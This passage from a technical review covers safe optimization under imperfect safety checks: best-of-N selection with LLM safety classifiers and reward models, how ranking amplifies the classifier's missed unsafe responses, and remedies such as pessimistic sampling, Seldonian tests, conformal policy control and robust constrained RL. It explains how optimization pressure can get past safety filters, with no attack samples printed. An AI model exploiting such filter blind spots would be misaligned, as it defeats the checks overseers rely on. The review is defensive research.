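| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 1 | 12.1 | 0 | 12.1 |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 256 | 1.0 | 13.8 | 14.8 |

Drawing more samples had one benefit, which was that the larger batches nearly always contained a safe alternative. With Beaver, the harm from ranking outweighed this benefit, and failures rose from 9.1 to 13.4 percent. With a second reward model, Skywork, failures fell to 6.8 percent.

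One plausible reason is that Beaver comes from Safe RLHF, a project that trains its reward model on judgments of helpfulness and leaves harm to a separate cost model (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*). A response that competently helps with a harmful request could therefore get a high reward. Wachi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that unsafe accepted responses were more common, relative to safe ones, among Beaver's highest scores than among Skywork's.

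The increase with Beaver is evidence of amplification, but the effect is much weaker than in the simulation, where failure was nearly certain. Many prompts gave the system no opportunity to fail. In the run with ShieldGemma, a classifier from Google, the reported figures imply that only about 40 percent of prompts had any unsafe accepted response among the 256. When both safe and unsafe responses were available, an unsafe one ranked highest 35 percent of the time. That run is also weaker evidence than the main one, because the failure rate rose by only 2.7 percentage points and the two rates compared have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points.

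The labels may also be wrong. If Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier miss the same harmful responses, the study counts those responses as safe. If the HarmBench classifier wrongly flags a harmless style that Beaver rewards, the study overstates the increase. GPT-5 mini also rated the returned responses for safety and usefulness, and its ratings got worse as $N$ grew while Beaver's reward rose. This supports the main finding, but it also relies on a model's judgment. People would have to label a sample of the returned responses to settle whether the labels are accurate.

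### Filter accuracy and stricter thresholds

The Beaver and Skywork runs used the same responses, classifier decisions and labels. Any measure of Llama Guard's accuracy is therefore identical in both, yet one system failed about twice as often as the other. Predicting which system is safer requires testing the classifier on the responses that the reward model ranks highest, not just testing the classifier on its own.

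Iyengar found a similar reversal for correctness. The Weaver system scores answers by combining many judges and reward models. On a set of mathematics problems, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for picking among answers that language-model judges had accepted. On graduate-level science questions, choosing by Weaver score was correct only about 43 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 percent for a single accept-or-reject judgment.

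*ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves that accuracy depends on the shape of the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold changes. It concludes that results with few samples generally can't predict results with many. Skywork's improvement up to 256 samples therefore doesn't guarantee improvement at 10,000.

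Raising the threshold only delays the failure to a larger $N$ if some high-scoring unsafe responses still pass. In the 1 percent case, suppose that a stricter threshold halves the share of unsafe accepted samples to 0.5 percent. Failure at $N = 100$ falls from 63 to 39 percent, but at $N = 200$ it is 63 percent again. A stricter threshold can remove the problem entirely when safe and unsafe scores separate cleanly, though real scores seldom do. In the three-class simulation, every unsafe accepted response had a safety score of 0.90 and every safe one 0.95, so raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.92 would have been enough.

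A stricter threshold also discards safe responses. Let $\kappa$ be the share of unsafe responses among accepted ones, $q$ the share of all responses that the classifier accepts, and $\varepsilon_g$ the classifier's root-mean-square error. Wachi and colleagues show that

$$\kappa \le \frac{\varepsilon_g^2}{b^2 q}$$

Raising $b$ from 0.80 to 0.95 increases $b^2$ by 41 percent. If the share accepted falls from 80 to 50 percent at the same time, the bound becomes about 14 percent looser. Actual contamination may still fall, since the bound is only an upper limit. But if the stricter threshold removes mainly safe, detailed answers and leaves short refusals, the search has weaker alternatives to the remaining unsafe answers. Wachi and colleagues report only one main threshold for Llama Guard, so their experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

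Iyengar varied the threshold in a test where software agents repaired bugs and a language model scored their patches. With one attempt per bug, accepting only patches that scored at least 0.5 cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the check rejected correct patches and the agent had no other attempt to submit. The best results came from using no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter filter with four or more. These figures count an empty answer as a failure. A safety system may prefer to return nothing, in which case a strict threshold makes it less useful but does not cause harm.

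A threshold can also become too lenient when developers replace the language model. Iyengar found that, for 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models passed a fixed threshold more often than those from the smaller one. The pattern disappeared after he reset the thresholds so that 90 percent of each Llama model's correct answers passed. Tests that only pass or fail an answer have no threshold to adjust. On one set of programming problems, the basic tests accepted 1.5 percent of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o.

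LARA, a method from Chittepu and colleagues, applies the Lagrangian method after training and uses no threshold. It ranks responses by reward minus $\lambda$ times a learned cost, and sets $\lambda$ on a small sample of prompts. A hard filter with a threshold of 0.95 treats safety scores of 0.951 and 0.999 alike, whereas LARA's ranking reflects such differences. However, a high enough reward can offset a high cost. LARA also assumes the learned cost is correct, so an unsafe response with a low learned cost incurs almost no penalty, just as it would pass a filter.

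### Limiting how far selection can go

If contamination is hard to remove, a designer can still limit amplification. Constrained pessimistic sampling, which Wachi and colleagues abbreviate to cPes, draws the final response at random from the accepted ones, with higher probabilities for higher rewards. It first clips very high and very low rewards to a fixed range, then gives each accepted response $y$ the weight

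$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\tilde r(y) - \tau}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\tilde r(y)$ is the clipped reward and $\beta$ sets how cautious the method is. The method chooses $\tau$ so that the weights average 1. A weight of 3 makes a response three times as likely to be returned as it would be under an even draw.

For example, suppose 99 safe responses each have a reward of 0.8 and one unsafe response has a reward of 3.0. Plain selection always returns the unsafe response, and a uniform random draw returns it 1 percent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the unsafe response has a weight of about 3.2 and each safe response has a weight of 0.98, so cPes returns the unsafe one 3.2 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.02$, cPes puts all the weight on the unsafe response, so it behaves like plain selection.

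The guarantee applies to any selection rule that stays close to an even draw over accepted responses. If $C$ is the average squared weight under that draw, then

$$\big|\,\mathbb{P}(\text{unsafe response}) - \kappa\,\big| \le \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

An even draw has $C = 1$ and fails with probability exactly $\kappa$. For cPes, $C$ is at most 1 plus the width of the clipping range divided by $\beta$, regardless of $N$. In the three-class simulation, the clipping range was 0 to 4, $\beta$ was 1 and $\kappa$ was 0.025, so $C$ is at most 5 and the failure rate at most 34 percent. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound here, because no weight can exceed 5 and so the failure rate can't exceed $5\kappa$, or 12.5 percent. The measured rate stayed between 1.5 and 2.4 percent at every $N$ up to 8,192, but it reached 15 percent when $\beta$ was lowered to 0.02.

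The weighting adapts a method from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025). They proved that choosing the response with the highest learned reward can eventually make responses worse as $N$ grows, and that a rule with this kind of weighting avoids the decline. Their setting had no safety filter. Wachi and colleagues apply the weighting only to responses the filter accepts, so the guarantee applies to a set that may still include unsafe responses that the filter missed.

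The same restraint can make a system less safe. With Skywork and 256 samples, cPes failed 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.8 percent for plain selection. Skywork tended to rank safe responses highest, and cPes benefited less from this than plain selection because it chose more evenly among the responses. cPes therefore protects against a reward model that favours unsafe responses, but a designer with good evidence that the reward model ranks safe responses highest at the batch size in use would do better without it.

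### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (April 2026) change the reward score instead of limiting the selection. They argue that the weighting of Huang and colleagues is too conservative because it restrains every departure from typical responses, including real improvements. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The prediction error should be small for familiar responses and large for unusual ones, so they subtract a multiple of this error from the reward, much as MOPO does with its estimate of model error. The system returns the response with the highest adjusted reward and needs only one reward model rather than an ensemble.

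On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, plain selection reached 79.3 percent correct at its best batch size and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 samples. With the penalty, accuracy reached 82.6 percent at the best batch size and was 81.1 percent at 512 samples. In one example, the penalty moved a wordy wrong answer that ignored the required format from near the top of 1,000 responses to near the bottom.

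They trained the predictor only on GSM8K and also tried it on harder tasks:

| Correct answers at 512 samples | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. The penalty partly rewards a familiar format, so some of the gain may come from answers that the marking program could read. Larger predictors matched the features more closely but led to slightly lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger predictors predicting unusual responses too well.

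None of these tests involved safety. Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety, but it can only penalize unsafe responses that are unusual. In the Llama Guard experiment, 9.1 percent of single accepted responses were already unsafe. Ordinary output from that model would include many such responses, so a predictor trained on it would probably not flag them as unusual. Their proof has the same gap because it assumes a linear reward whose errors lie entirely in unfamiliar directions. The method seems better suited to unusual responses that the reward model scores too highly than to common unsafe responses that the safety classifier accepts.

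### When each sample depends on earlier scores

The bounds for constrained best-of-$N$ require independent samples from a fixed source. They would cover a robot that draws $N$ complete routes from an unchanging policy, discards those that fail a learned safety check, and follows the remaining route with the highest reward. They don't cover tree search, answers that a model revises after seeing a score, or agents that plan in stages, because earlier scores influence later samples. Wachi and colleagues suspect that these methods amplify classifier errors more, but have no measurements.

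A related failure occurs when a network scores partial answers and those scores steer the next step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* starts from the observation that seemingly harmless errors in the scores can grow during generation until standard methods fail catastrophically. Reinforcement learning has a similar feedback loop. Each update makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so if the policy trains on responses that the classifier wrongly accepted, contamination can rise from one round to the next.

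## Bounds that stay valid after optimization

Selection rules such as cPes reduce failures by restraining the search. A designer can instead let the optimizer search freely and use a safety bound that holds for whichever policy it selects. The simplest ways to get such a bound are to correct for the number of candidate policies or to test the selected policy on data the optimizer never used.

### Correcting for the number of candidates

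Suppose that a run either violates the constraint or doesn't, and that engineers test each of $K$ candidate policies in $n$ independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, limits the error for one candidate, and adding up the failure probabilities extends it to all of them, as before. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

$$\text{true violation rate} \le \text{measured rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

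With 1,000 runs per candidate and $\delta$ at 5 percent, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for one candidate and 7.0 for 1,000. About 3,300 runs per candidate bring the margin for 1,000 candidates back to 3.9 points, but that takes 3.3 million runs if every policy needs its own. Far fewer are needed when the same records can be used to score all the candidates, for example when the candidates differ only in a threshold.

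*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Learn Then Test for comparison. The method tests whether each candidate setting's risk is below the limit, and it controls the probability of wrongly accepting any of them.

### A final test on unseen data

Reinforcement learning doesn't produce a fixed list of candidates to correct for. A final test avoids this problem because only one policy takes it. In 2019, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built such a test into what they called Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. These algorithms work in three steps:

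1. Split the data into two sets.
2. Use the first set to choose one candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second set to compute a bound on the candidate's undesirable behaviour. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The second set is not used to choose the candidate, so a pointwise guarantee is enough, however long the search on the first set was. In the earlier example of 1,000 unsafe policies, a search had a 74 percent chance of finding one that passed. On fresh data, that policy would have only a 0.13 percent chance of passing.

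Thomas and colleagues write the requirement as

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $a(D)$ is whatever the algorithm returns from data $D$, and $g$ is positive if its behaviour is worse than the user allows. Returning no solution counts as compliance. UMass' *AI Safety*, the project's own introduction, explains that an algorithm needs this option because users may ask for something impossible, or for high confidence from very little data.

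In one experiment, algorithms chose rules for dosing insulin in a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A new rule was not allowed to make low blood sugar more common than under the old one. A standard algorithm estimated the performance of every rule from the same data and returned the one with the best estimate. It often returned rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the old rule with one to five months of data.

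With plenty of data, the algorithm rarely fails to return a solution. In predicting grades for 43,303 Brazilian students, standard methods overpredicted men's grades relative to women's by about 0.3 points. Two Seldonian versions kept the difference within 0.05 points and never returned "No Solution Found".

The guarantee also depends on the statistical test. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as treating an average as normally distributed. This is risky when violations are rare. If a policy violates its constraint in 1 percent of runs, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 test runs will contain no violation. In that case, Student's t test would give an upper bound of zero, because the recorded losses don't vary. Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of 12 percent, which is valid but may be too loose for any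 policy to pass.

### Testing until something passes

After a refusal, a designer will usually change the training and try again. Suppose that an unsafe policy passes the test 5 percent of the time. If the designer tries 20 unsafe policies and the test errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A designer who keeps trying until a policy passes the test is using the test to select policies, so the designer's retries are part of the optimization. Each attempt has a 5 percent chance of a false pass, even if the designer collects new data for it. To keep the overall chance at or below 5 percent, the designer has to divide that 5 percent among the attempts, which leaves 0.25 percent for each of 20 attempts.

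The division works even if all candidates are tested on the same data, provided the designer sees only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. The seventh candidate is then the one the designer would propose after six failures, whatever the details of the test data. If the designer also sees the scores, the next candidate can depend on those details. Training could then favour a policy that does well on these particular runs, and a correction for 20 fixed candidates no longer covers it. Hiding the scores is an easy precaution, but it denies engineers information they would like to have when repairing a policy.

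### Conformal calibration and how a choice breaks it

Conformal prediction sets a bound from recorded errors, as in the example where the bound was the 95th smallest of 99. Conformal risk control extends this to other losses. Suppose that a program deletes every claim in a medical answer whose confidence score is below a threshold, and that the loss is 1 if any false claim remains. The method works as follows:

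1. Collect $n$ calibration answers and record the loss of each at every threshold.
2. Add one imaginary answer with the worst possible loss, $B$.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the average of these $n+1$ losses is at most $\alpha$, the accepted risk.

With 99 answers and $\alpha$ at 5 percent, at most four may still contain a false claim, because the imaginary 100th answer counts as a fifth failure. The new answer is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss is at most 5 percent.

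Like any conformal bound, this one requires the new case to come from the same process as the calibration cases. That may stop being true if the result determines how a machine behaves. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the calibrated margin itself causes the failure.

A vehicle starts at a position $x$ between 0 and 1 and must not go below 0. The controller's model predicts that a command $u$ moves the vehicle at velocity $u$. The true velocity is $-(1+x)u$, so the vehicle moves in the opposite direction from the prediction. Each calibration run applies a constant command of −0.3 for two seconds, which moves the vehicle away from the boundary, so every run is safe. In 90 percent of the runs, the model's largest error stays below about 1.34.

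A barrier-function filter then uses 1.34 as its margin and requires $u \ge 1.34 - 0.5x$. The model predicts that this command moves the vehicle away from the boundary, but in every run the command drives the vehicle across it within 1.2 seconds, and the model error always exceeds 1.34. A larger margin would make the vehicle cross sooner. A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but it shows that a margin calibrated under one controller can make another one unsafe.

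The choice also depends on the calibration data, so a designer who picks the most aggressive policy that still looks safe runs into the selection effect again.

### Conformal Policy Control

The method that Prinster and colleagues published in March 2026 makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. It starts with a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose true risk is at most $\alpha$, and an optimized policy $\pi_t$ about which it assumes almost nothing. It then mixes the two by capping how much more likely an action may become:

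$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_t(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the situation, $a$ is the action, and $\beta$ is the cap on the likelihood ratio $\pi_t/\pi_0$. A very small cap gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimized policy.

Suppose the warehouse robot's safe policy takes the main aisle on 98 percent of trips and the dim corridor on 2 percent, while the optimized policy takes the corridor on 90 percent. The mixed policy then uses the corridor on 17 percent of trips with a cap of 1, 50 percent with a cap of 5, and 90 percent with a cap of 45 or more. If every corridor trip comes too close to the worker and the accepted risk is 5 percent, the cap can be at most about 0.26.

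To find the cap from data, the algorithm uses trips recorded under the safe policy. It knows both policies' action probabilities, so it can reweight each recorded trip by how much more or less often the mixed policy would make it. It also adds an imaginary trip with the worst loss and the largest weight $\tilde w_{\max}$. The estimated risk is

$$\hat R(\beta) = \sum_i \tilde w_i^{(\beta)}\,\ell_i + \tilde w_{\max}^{(\beta)}\,B$$

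where $\ell_i$ is the loss recorded on trip $i$ and the weights add up to 1. With 1,000 recorded trips, 20 of them through the corridor, a cap of 0.26 gives an estimate of 5.2 percent. The algorithm would therefore settle on about 0.25.

The search starts at the smallest cap and stops when the estimate first exceeds $\alpha$, so it accepts a cap only if all smaller caps also pass. The estimate can rise above $\alpha$ and then fall below it by chance at a larger cap, and a search that started from the largest cap would stop at that cap.

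The resulting guarantee covers the policy that the algorithm selects:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case is replaced. If that change averages 1 percent, the bound in the warehouse is just under 6 percent. The theorem assumes exact weights, which involve a sum over every possible order of the data. This is too expensive to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights in practice, and the proof doesn't cover the approximation.

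The robot can choose a route by rejection sampling. It draws a route from the optimized policy, accepts it with probability $\min(1, \beta\pi_0/\pi_t)$, and draws again if the route is rejected. At a cap of 0.25, it accepts every aisle route and about one corridor route in 180, so it needs roughly ten draws per trip. Drawing from the safe policy instead, with a different acceptance rule, takes fewer than three draws. The designer can change the accepted risk later without retraining either policy.

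The method's main drawback is that it keeps the robot close to its old behaviour. If the aisle takes 100 seconds and the corridor 80, an average trip takes 99.6 seconds under the safe policy, 82 under the optimized one and about 99 with the cap. Little of the lost speed was useful here, because it came from unsafe trips. But the cap depends only on the likelihood ratio, so it would restrict a fast and perfectly safe route just as much if that route were equally unusual.

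### Three experiments

The first experiment by Prinster and colleagues tests their extension of conformal risk control without changing the policy. They filtered claims in medical answers and limited the loss, defined as the share of the remaining claims that were false. Ordinary conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the filter gets stricter, but this one can. Deleting one true claim from an answer with three true claims and one false one raises the false share from 25 to 33 percent. At all 20 limits tested, from 0.5 to 10 percent, the new method kept the average false share at or below the limit. It retained at least as many true claims as Learn Then Test, and often many more.

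In the second experiment, a program selected records to learn from in datasets on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. It favored records where its predictions were uncertain, and the researchers had designed the constraint to forbid many of these. Policy control held violations to the 20 percent target over ten rounds while prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended lower than it did without the constraint.

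The third experiment used a small language model to design sequences of 32 symbols, scored by an artificial test function that imitates the design of biological molecules. Some sequences were infeasible, like a protein that cells can't produce. Without control, over 80 percent of the model's proposals were soon infeasible. Policy control kept the share of infeasible proposals near the limit the researchers set. Limits above 60 percent led to slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

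These experiments support the method's central claim that a user can set the risk directly. They are weaker evidence about strict safety limits, because the reported performance gains came at loose limits. A design program allowed to fail 60 percent of the time has a very different task from a robot allowed to fail once in 10,000 trips.

### Enlarging the margin before an update

Conformal Policy Control limits how far the policy moves. The controllers of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, from June 2026, accept a new controller and enlarge the margin to cover the move. Like the vehicle example, they use a filter whose margin $r$ should exceed the model's largest error during a run. In each round, the engineers run the current controller from randomly drawn starting points, record the largest error in each run and compute a conformal bound $q_j$. The next margin must satisfy

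$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|$$

The last term bounds how much the error can grow because the controller changes, and $\kappa$ describes how sensitive the error is to the margin. The new margin appears on both sides, since a larger margin changes the controller more. For example, with $\kappa = 0.3$, an old margin of 2.0 and a measured bound of 2.3, the smallest valid new margin is 2.43. With high probability over the calibration data, the next controller's error then stays within the new margin in at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of runs.

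In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the target was 90 percent. The table gives results after 20 rounds.

| How the margin was set | Final margin | Runs with model error inside the margin | Runs that stayed clear of obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated every round | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, with allowance for the update | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

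Only the last method met the target, with a margin just 6 percent larger than the one calibrated once. All three margins prevented every collision, so the maze results show that the allowance keeps the error bound valid, but not that it prevents accidents.

A simulated quadcopter gives a better reason to recalibrate. With a large margin, the drone kept stopping sharply in front of areas that the filter closed off, which increased the model's errors. At the initial margin of 2, the drone tried to fly around the obstacle course. A single calibration reduced the margin to 0.671, but the drone still got stuck. Repeated updates reduced it further, until the drone could fly through the course while keeping the required clearance. The old calibration was too cautious here, whereas in the vehicle example it was unsafe.

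The weak point is $\kappa$, whose theoretical bound grows exponentially with the length of a run. If small differences between two controllers grew by a factor of $e$ every second, they would grow about 160,000-fold over the maze's 12 seconds, and the required margin would be useless. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow engineers to estimate the sensitivity from data instead, which adds another probability of error. Their proof that the margins converge requires $\kappa$ below one third, but the pendulum and quadcopter experiments used 0.8 and 0.6. Each update also requires new calibration runs, 200 in the maze and 300 for the quadcopter, which would be expensive on a real machine.

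### From an average to a single deployment

Conformal Policy Control limits expected loss, averaged over the calibration data the designer might have collected. Suppose nine calibration sets in ten lead to a policy with a 2 percent risk, and the tenth leads to one with a 32 percent risk. The average is 5 percent, so a guarantee of at most 5 percent holds, but a company that deploys one robot fleet may have collected the tenth set.

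Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, answered this objection in November 2026. They require that the selected policy's risk exceed $\alpha$ with probability at most $\delta$. For a fixed list of candidates $\lambda$, with true risks $\ell(\lambda)$ and estimated risks $\hat\ell(\lambda)$, they consider the largest underestimate anywhere on the list:

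$$T = \max_{\lambda}\,\big(\ell(\lambda) - \hat\ell(\lambda)\big)$$

Let $q$ be the value that $T$ exceeds with probability $\delta$. A candidate passes if its estimated risk plus $q$ is at most $\alpha$. The optimizer may choose any candidate that passes, including the one with the highest reward, because $q$ covers all of them at once. If none passes, the system uses a known safe policy.

The exact value of $q$ is unknown, so the method estimates it by simulation. It multiplies each data point's contribution to the estimation error by a random number from a normal distribution, sums the results for each candidate policy, and records the largest sum. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of the maximum. Each repetition uses the same random numbers for all candidates, so similar policies get similar simulated errors. The resulting margin can therefore be smaller than one from a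 correction that adds up the candidates' failure probabilities as if each were a separate chance of error.

They tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and a set of safety questions that a language model could decline to answer. It had the lowest risk of the methods compared on all three tasks and met the limit as often as required. In a fourth test, on filtering medical claims, it met the limit reliably and was much less conservative than Learn Then Test. Risk control that limits only the average was even less conservative, but exceeded the limit too often to satisfy the stronger requirement.

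The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it becomes exact only as the amount of data grows without limit. It is least certain in the first rounds of a deployment, when the policy is newest. The evidence that the method withstands repeated optimization comes from the cancer and stock tasks, which are both fairly simple. Only those two updated the policy from the data it had collected. The safety questions used a fixed sequence of models, and the medical test changed only a threshold.

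### When the assumptions fail

Prinster and colleagues argue that needing a known safe policy is a mild requirement, because any existing policy qualifies if the user accepts its risk. That is true for loose limits. For strict ones, somebody has to establish the risk first, and showing with 95 percent confidence that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a violation. The safe policy also limits what the new one can learn, because the cap prevents the new policy from taking any action that the safe one never takes.

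The guarantee assumes a stationary environment, because calibration data describe only the situations in which engineers collected them. If the warehouse adds a night shift, or workers start crossing the aisle because the robot has become faster, the old losses no longer describe the risk. The Seldonian test has the same limitation. Engineers can monitor for such changes and recalibrate, but the guarantee doesn't cover the period before they notice.

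Conformal Policy Control needs the probability that each policy assigns to an action. A language model provides this for a whole response. Many robot controllers choose a single action with certainty, so the ratio of the probabilities under two such policies is usually zero or infinite. Long tasks make the method hard to use even when policies choose actions randomly. If a new policy makes each of 100 successive actions 10 percent more likely, the probability ratio for the whole run is about 13,800, so a few recorded runs would dominate the estimate. Guo and colleagues leave safe exploration in reinforcement learning to future work.

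Every method here assumes that the recorded losses are correct. In the medical experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and also judged whether reference answers supported each claim, so the guarantee limits only the claims that model labelled false. In the warehouse, the faulty sensor would record no violation in the corridor. The corridor policy would therefore pass a Seldonian test, and Conformal Policy Control would raise the cap until the robot took the corridor on 90 percent of trips. An adversary who could alter the calibration data could cause the same result.

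Accurate measurement is more practical during calibration than in permanent operation because it has to cover only a limited number of runs. A ceiling camera used for the 1,000 calibration trips would record the 20 corridor trips as violations, and the cap would stay at about 0.25.

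## Worst-case assumptions and what lies outside them

A worst-case constraint requires the policy to be safe for every member of an uncertainty set, such as all sensor errors up to 0.5 m or all braking rates above 5 m/s². Unlike a conformal bound, it doesn't rely on how often errors occur.

In a CMDP, the uncertain part is usually the transition model $p$, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. *Fuz-RL* (2026), a robust training method, starts from a nominal model and a radius $\epsilon$. For each state and action, its set $\mathcal P$ contains every distribution over next states within distance $\epsilon$ of the nominal one. The robust version of the training problem is

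$$\max_\pi \min_{p\in\mathcal P} J_R(\pi,p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p\in\mathcal P} J_C(\pi,p) \le d$$

where reward and cost now depend on the model as well as the policy. If the true model $p^*$ is in the set, then

$$J_C(\pi,p^*) \le \max_{p\in\mathcal P} J_C(\pi,p) \le d$$

for every policy that passes. This is a uniform guarantee, and the margin it needs doesn't grow with the number of candidates. An optimizer can search a billion policies for the fastest one and still not find an unsafe policy that passes. The guarantee depends on two conditions: the set must contain reality wherever the policy goes, and the software must compute the maximum exactly.

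### A set that is too small where the policy goes

A vehicle travelling at speed $v$ and braking at rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. At 10 m/s, with an assumed braking rate of 5 m/s², it needs 10 m. If the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m.

A driver travelling at 10 m/s who always starts braking 15 m from an obstacle can stop in time at any braking rate above 3.3 m/s², and so never tests the assumption that the vehicle can brake at 5 m/s². Years of driving like this without an accident are therefore little evidence that the assumption is right. An optimizer rewarded for speed brakes as late as the constraint allows, 10 m from the obstacle, and depends on the assumption at every stop. If the vehicle brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 4.5 m/s.

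The optimizer may also make the error more harmful. The same shortfall in braking adds 10 m to the stopping distance at 20 m/s, compared with 2.5 m at 10 m/s. If the brakes are weak only on a wet ramp that is also a shortcut, the policy will take the ramp, just as the warehouse robot took the dim corridor.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, built a similar choice into a small grid, where a short route to the target ran close to penalized squares and a longer one avoided them. Every move worked as intended during training, but moves could slip in the test. A standard constrained algorithm learned the short route, which risks breaking the safety limit when the robot slips. Their robust algorithm, which plans for the worst model in a set around the training model, learned the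 longer one.

Robust training is harder than ordinary constrained training because the Lagrangian method no longer has a zero duality gap. Ma and colleagues prove this with a problem of two states and two actions. They use a threshold that no policy in the example can reach, but the gap also exists at reachable thresholds. If the policy must collect at least 0.1 of a second reward in the worst case, the best policy earns 1.727, while the Lagrangian calculation gives 1.755. At the multiplier that produces this figure, two policies tie. One ignores the constraint, and the other collects 0.222, more than twice the requirement. A program that keeps adjusting the multiplier could therefore swing between violating the constraint and being overcautious. Choosing between the two policies at random before each run closes the gap in this example, but a policy that depends only on the current state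 can't do that.

Many safe reinforcement learning experiments train on a single model, with no uncertainty set. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured what happens when that model changes. They used eight algorithms to train controllers that recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated people with diabetes. They trained each controller on one patient and tested it on nine others with the same type of diabetes. The main measure was the share of time that blood sugar stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

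For seven of the algorithms, this share was 83 to 89 percent on the training patient and 74 to 78 percent on the others, a drop of 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth scored poorly on all patients. Among the seven, the two with the highest training scores lost 11.7 and 12.7 points, and the two with the lowest lost 8.4 and 8.9. We would expect this pattern if part of a high score came from fitting one patient's body. But seven algorithms are weak evidence, and scores varied by several points between training runs. Kwon and colleagues also did not test whether reward led the controllers to choose treatments that were safe only for the training patient, so we can't attribute the whole drop to margin exploitation.

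### A set of the wrong shape

A set can be too large in one direction and too small in another. Researchers who want an image classifier to withstand small disturbances often use the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. They train the classifier to give the same answer for every image in the set, and for some classifiers they can prove that it does.

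Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched the set of allowed perturbations for changes that matter to people. They used handwritten digits and a perturbation limit of $\epsilon = 0.4$. A program took each digit, found the most similar image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original toward it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results. At least 70 percent of them agreed on a new digit for 37 percent of the program's 100 images and 88 percent of the handmade ones.

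One classifier was proven to give the correct label for at least 87 percent of test images under any change an adversary could make within the allowed set. It gave the original label to 96 percent of the program's images, as expected from the proof, but agreed with the human labels on only 63 percent of those images and 12 percent of the handmade ones. Although the proof was correct, the set included images that had become different digits, so the classifier had learned to ignore the difference. The set also left out harmless changes, such as moving a digit slightly to one side, which can turn a black pixel white.

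Enlarging this set makes the problem worse. When people read one of the program's images as a new digit, an ordinary classifier agreed with them 51 percent of the time, while five classifiers built to resist disturbances agreed 8 to 27 percent of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues trained classifiers with increasing values of $\epsilon$, agreement fell. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data helped, but classifiers trained for large $\epsilon$ still did worse than the ordinary one.

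There is also provably no easy way to find the right shape, because a distance measure that always places images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits would itself solve the classification problem.

These were small, simple images, and people made the changes deliberately. Still, a robot's safety check could have the same flaw. Suppose engineers train an obstacle detector to ignore any change to fewer than 50 laser points, so that stray reflections don't stop the robot. If a person's outstretched arm covers only 40 points, the detector ignores the arm too, and a policy rewarded for speed may learn to pass close to it.

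### A worst case estimated from simulators

Finding the worst model in a set takes a lot of computation, so roboticists often sample from the set instead. In domain randomization, they train a policy in many simulators with different physical properties and limit its average cost across them. But the average can stay within the limit even if the policy does badly in one simulator or on rare runs.

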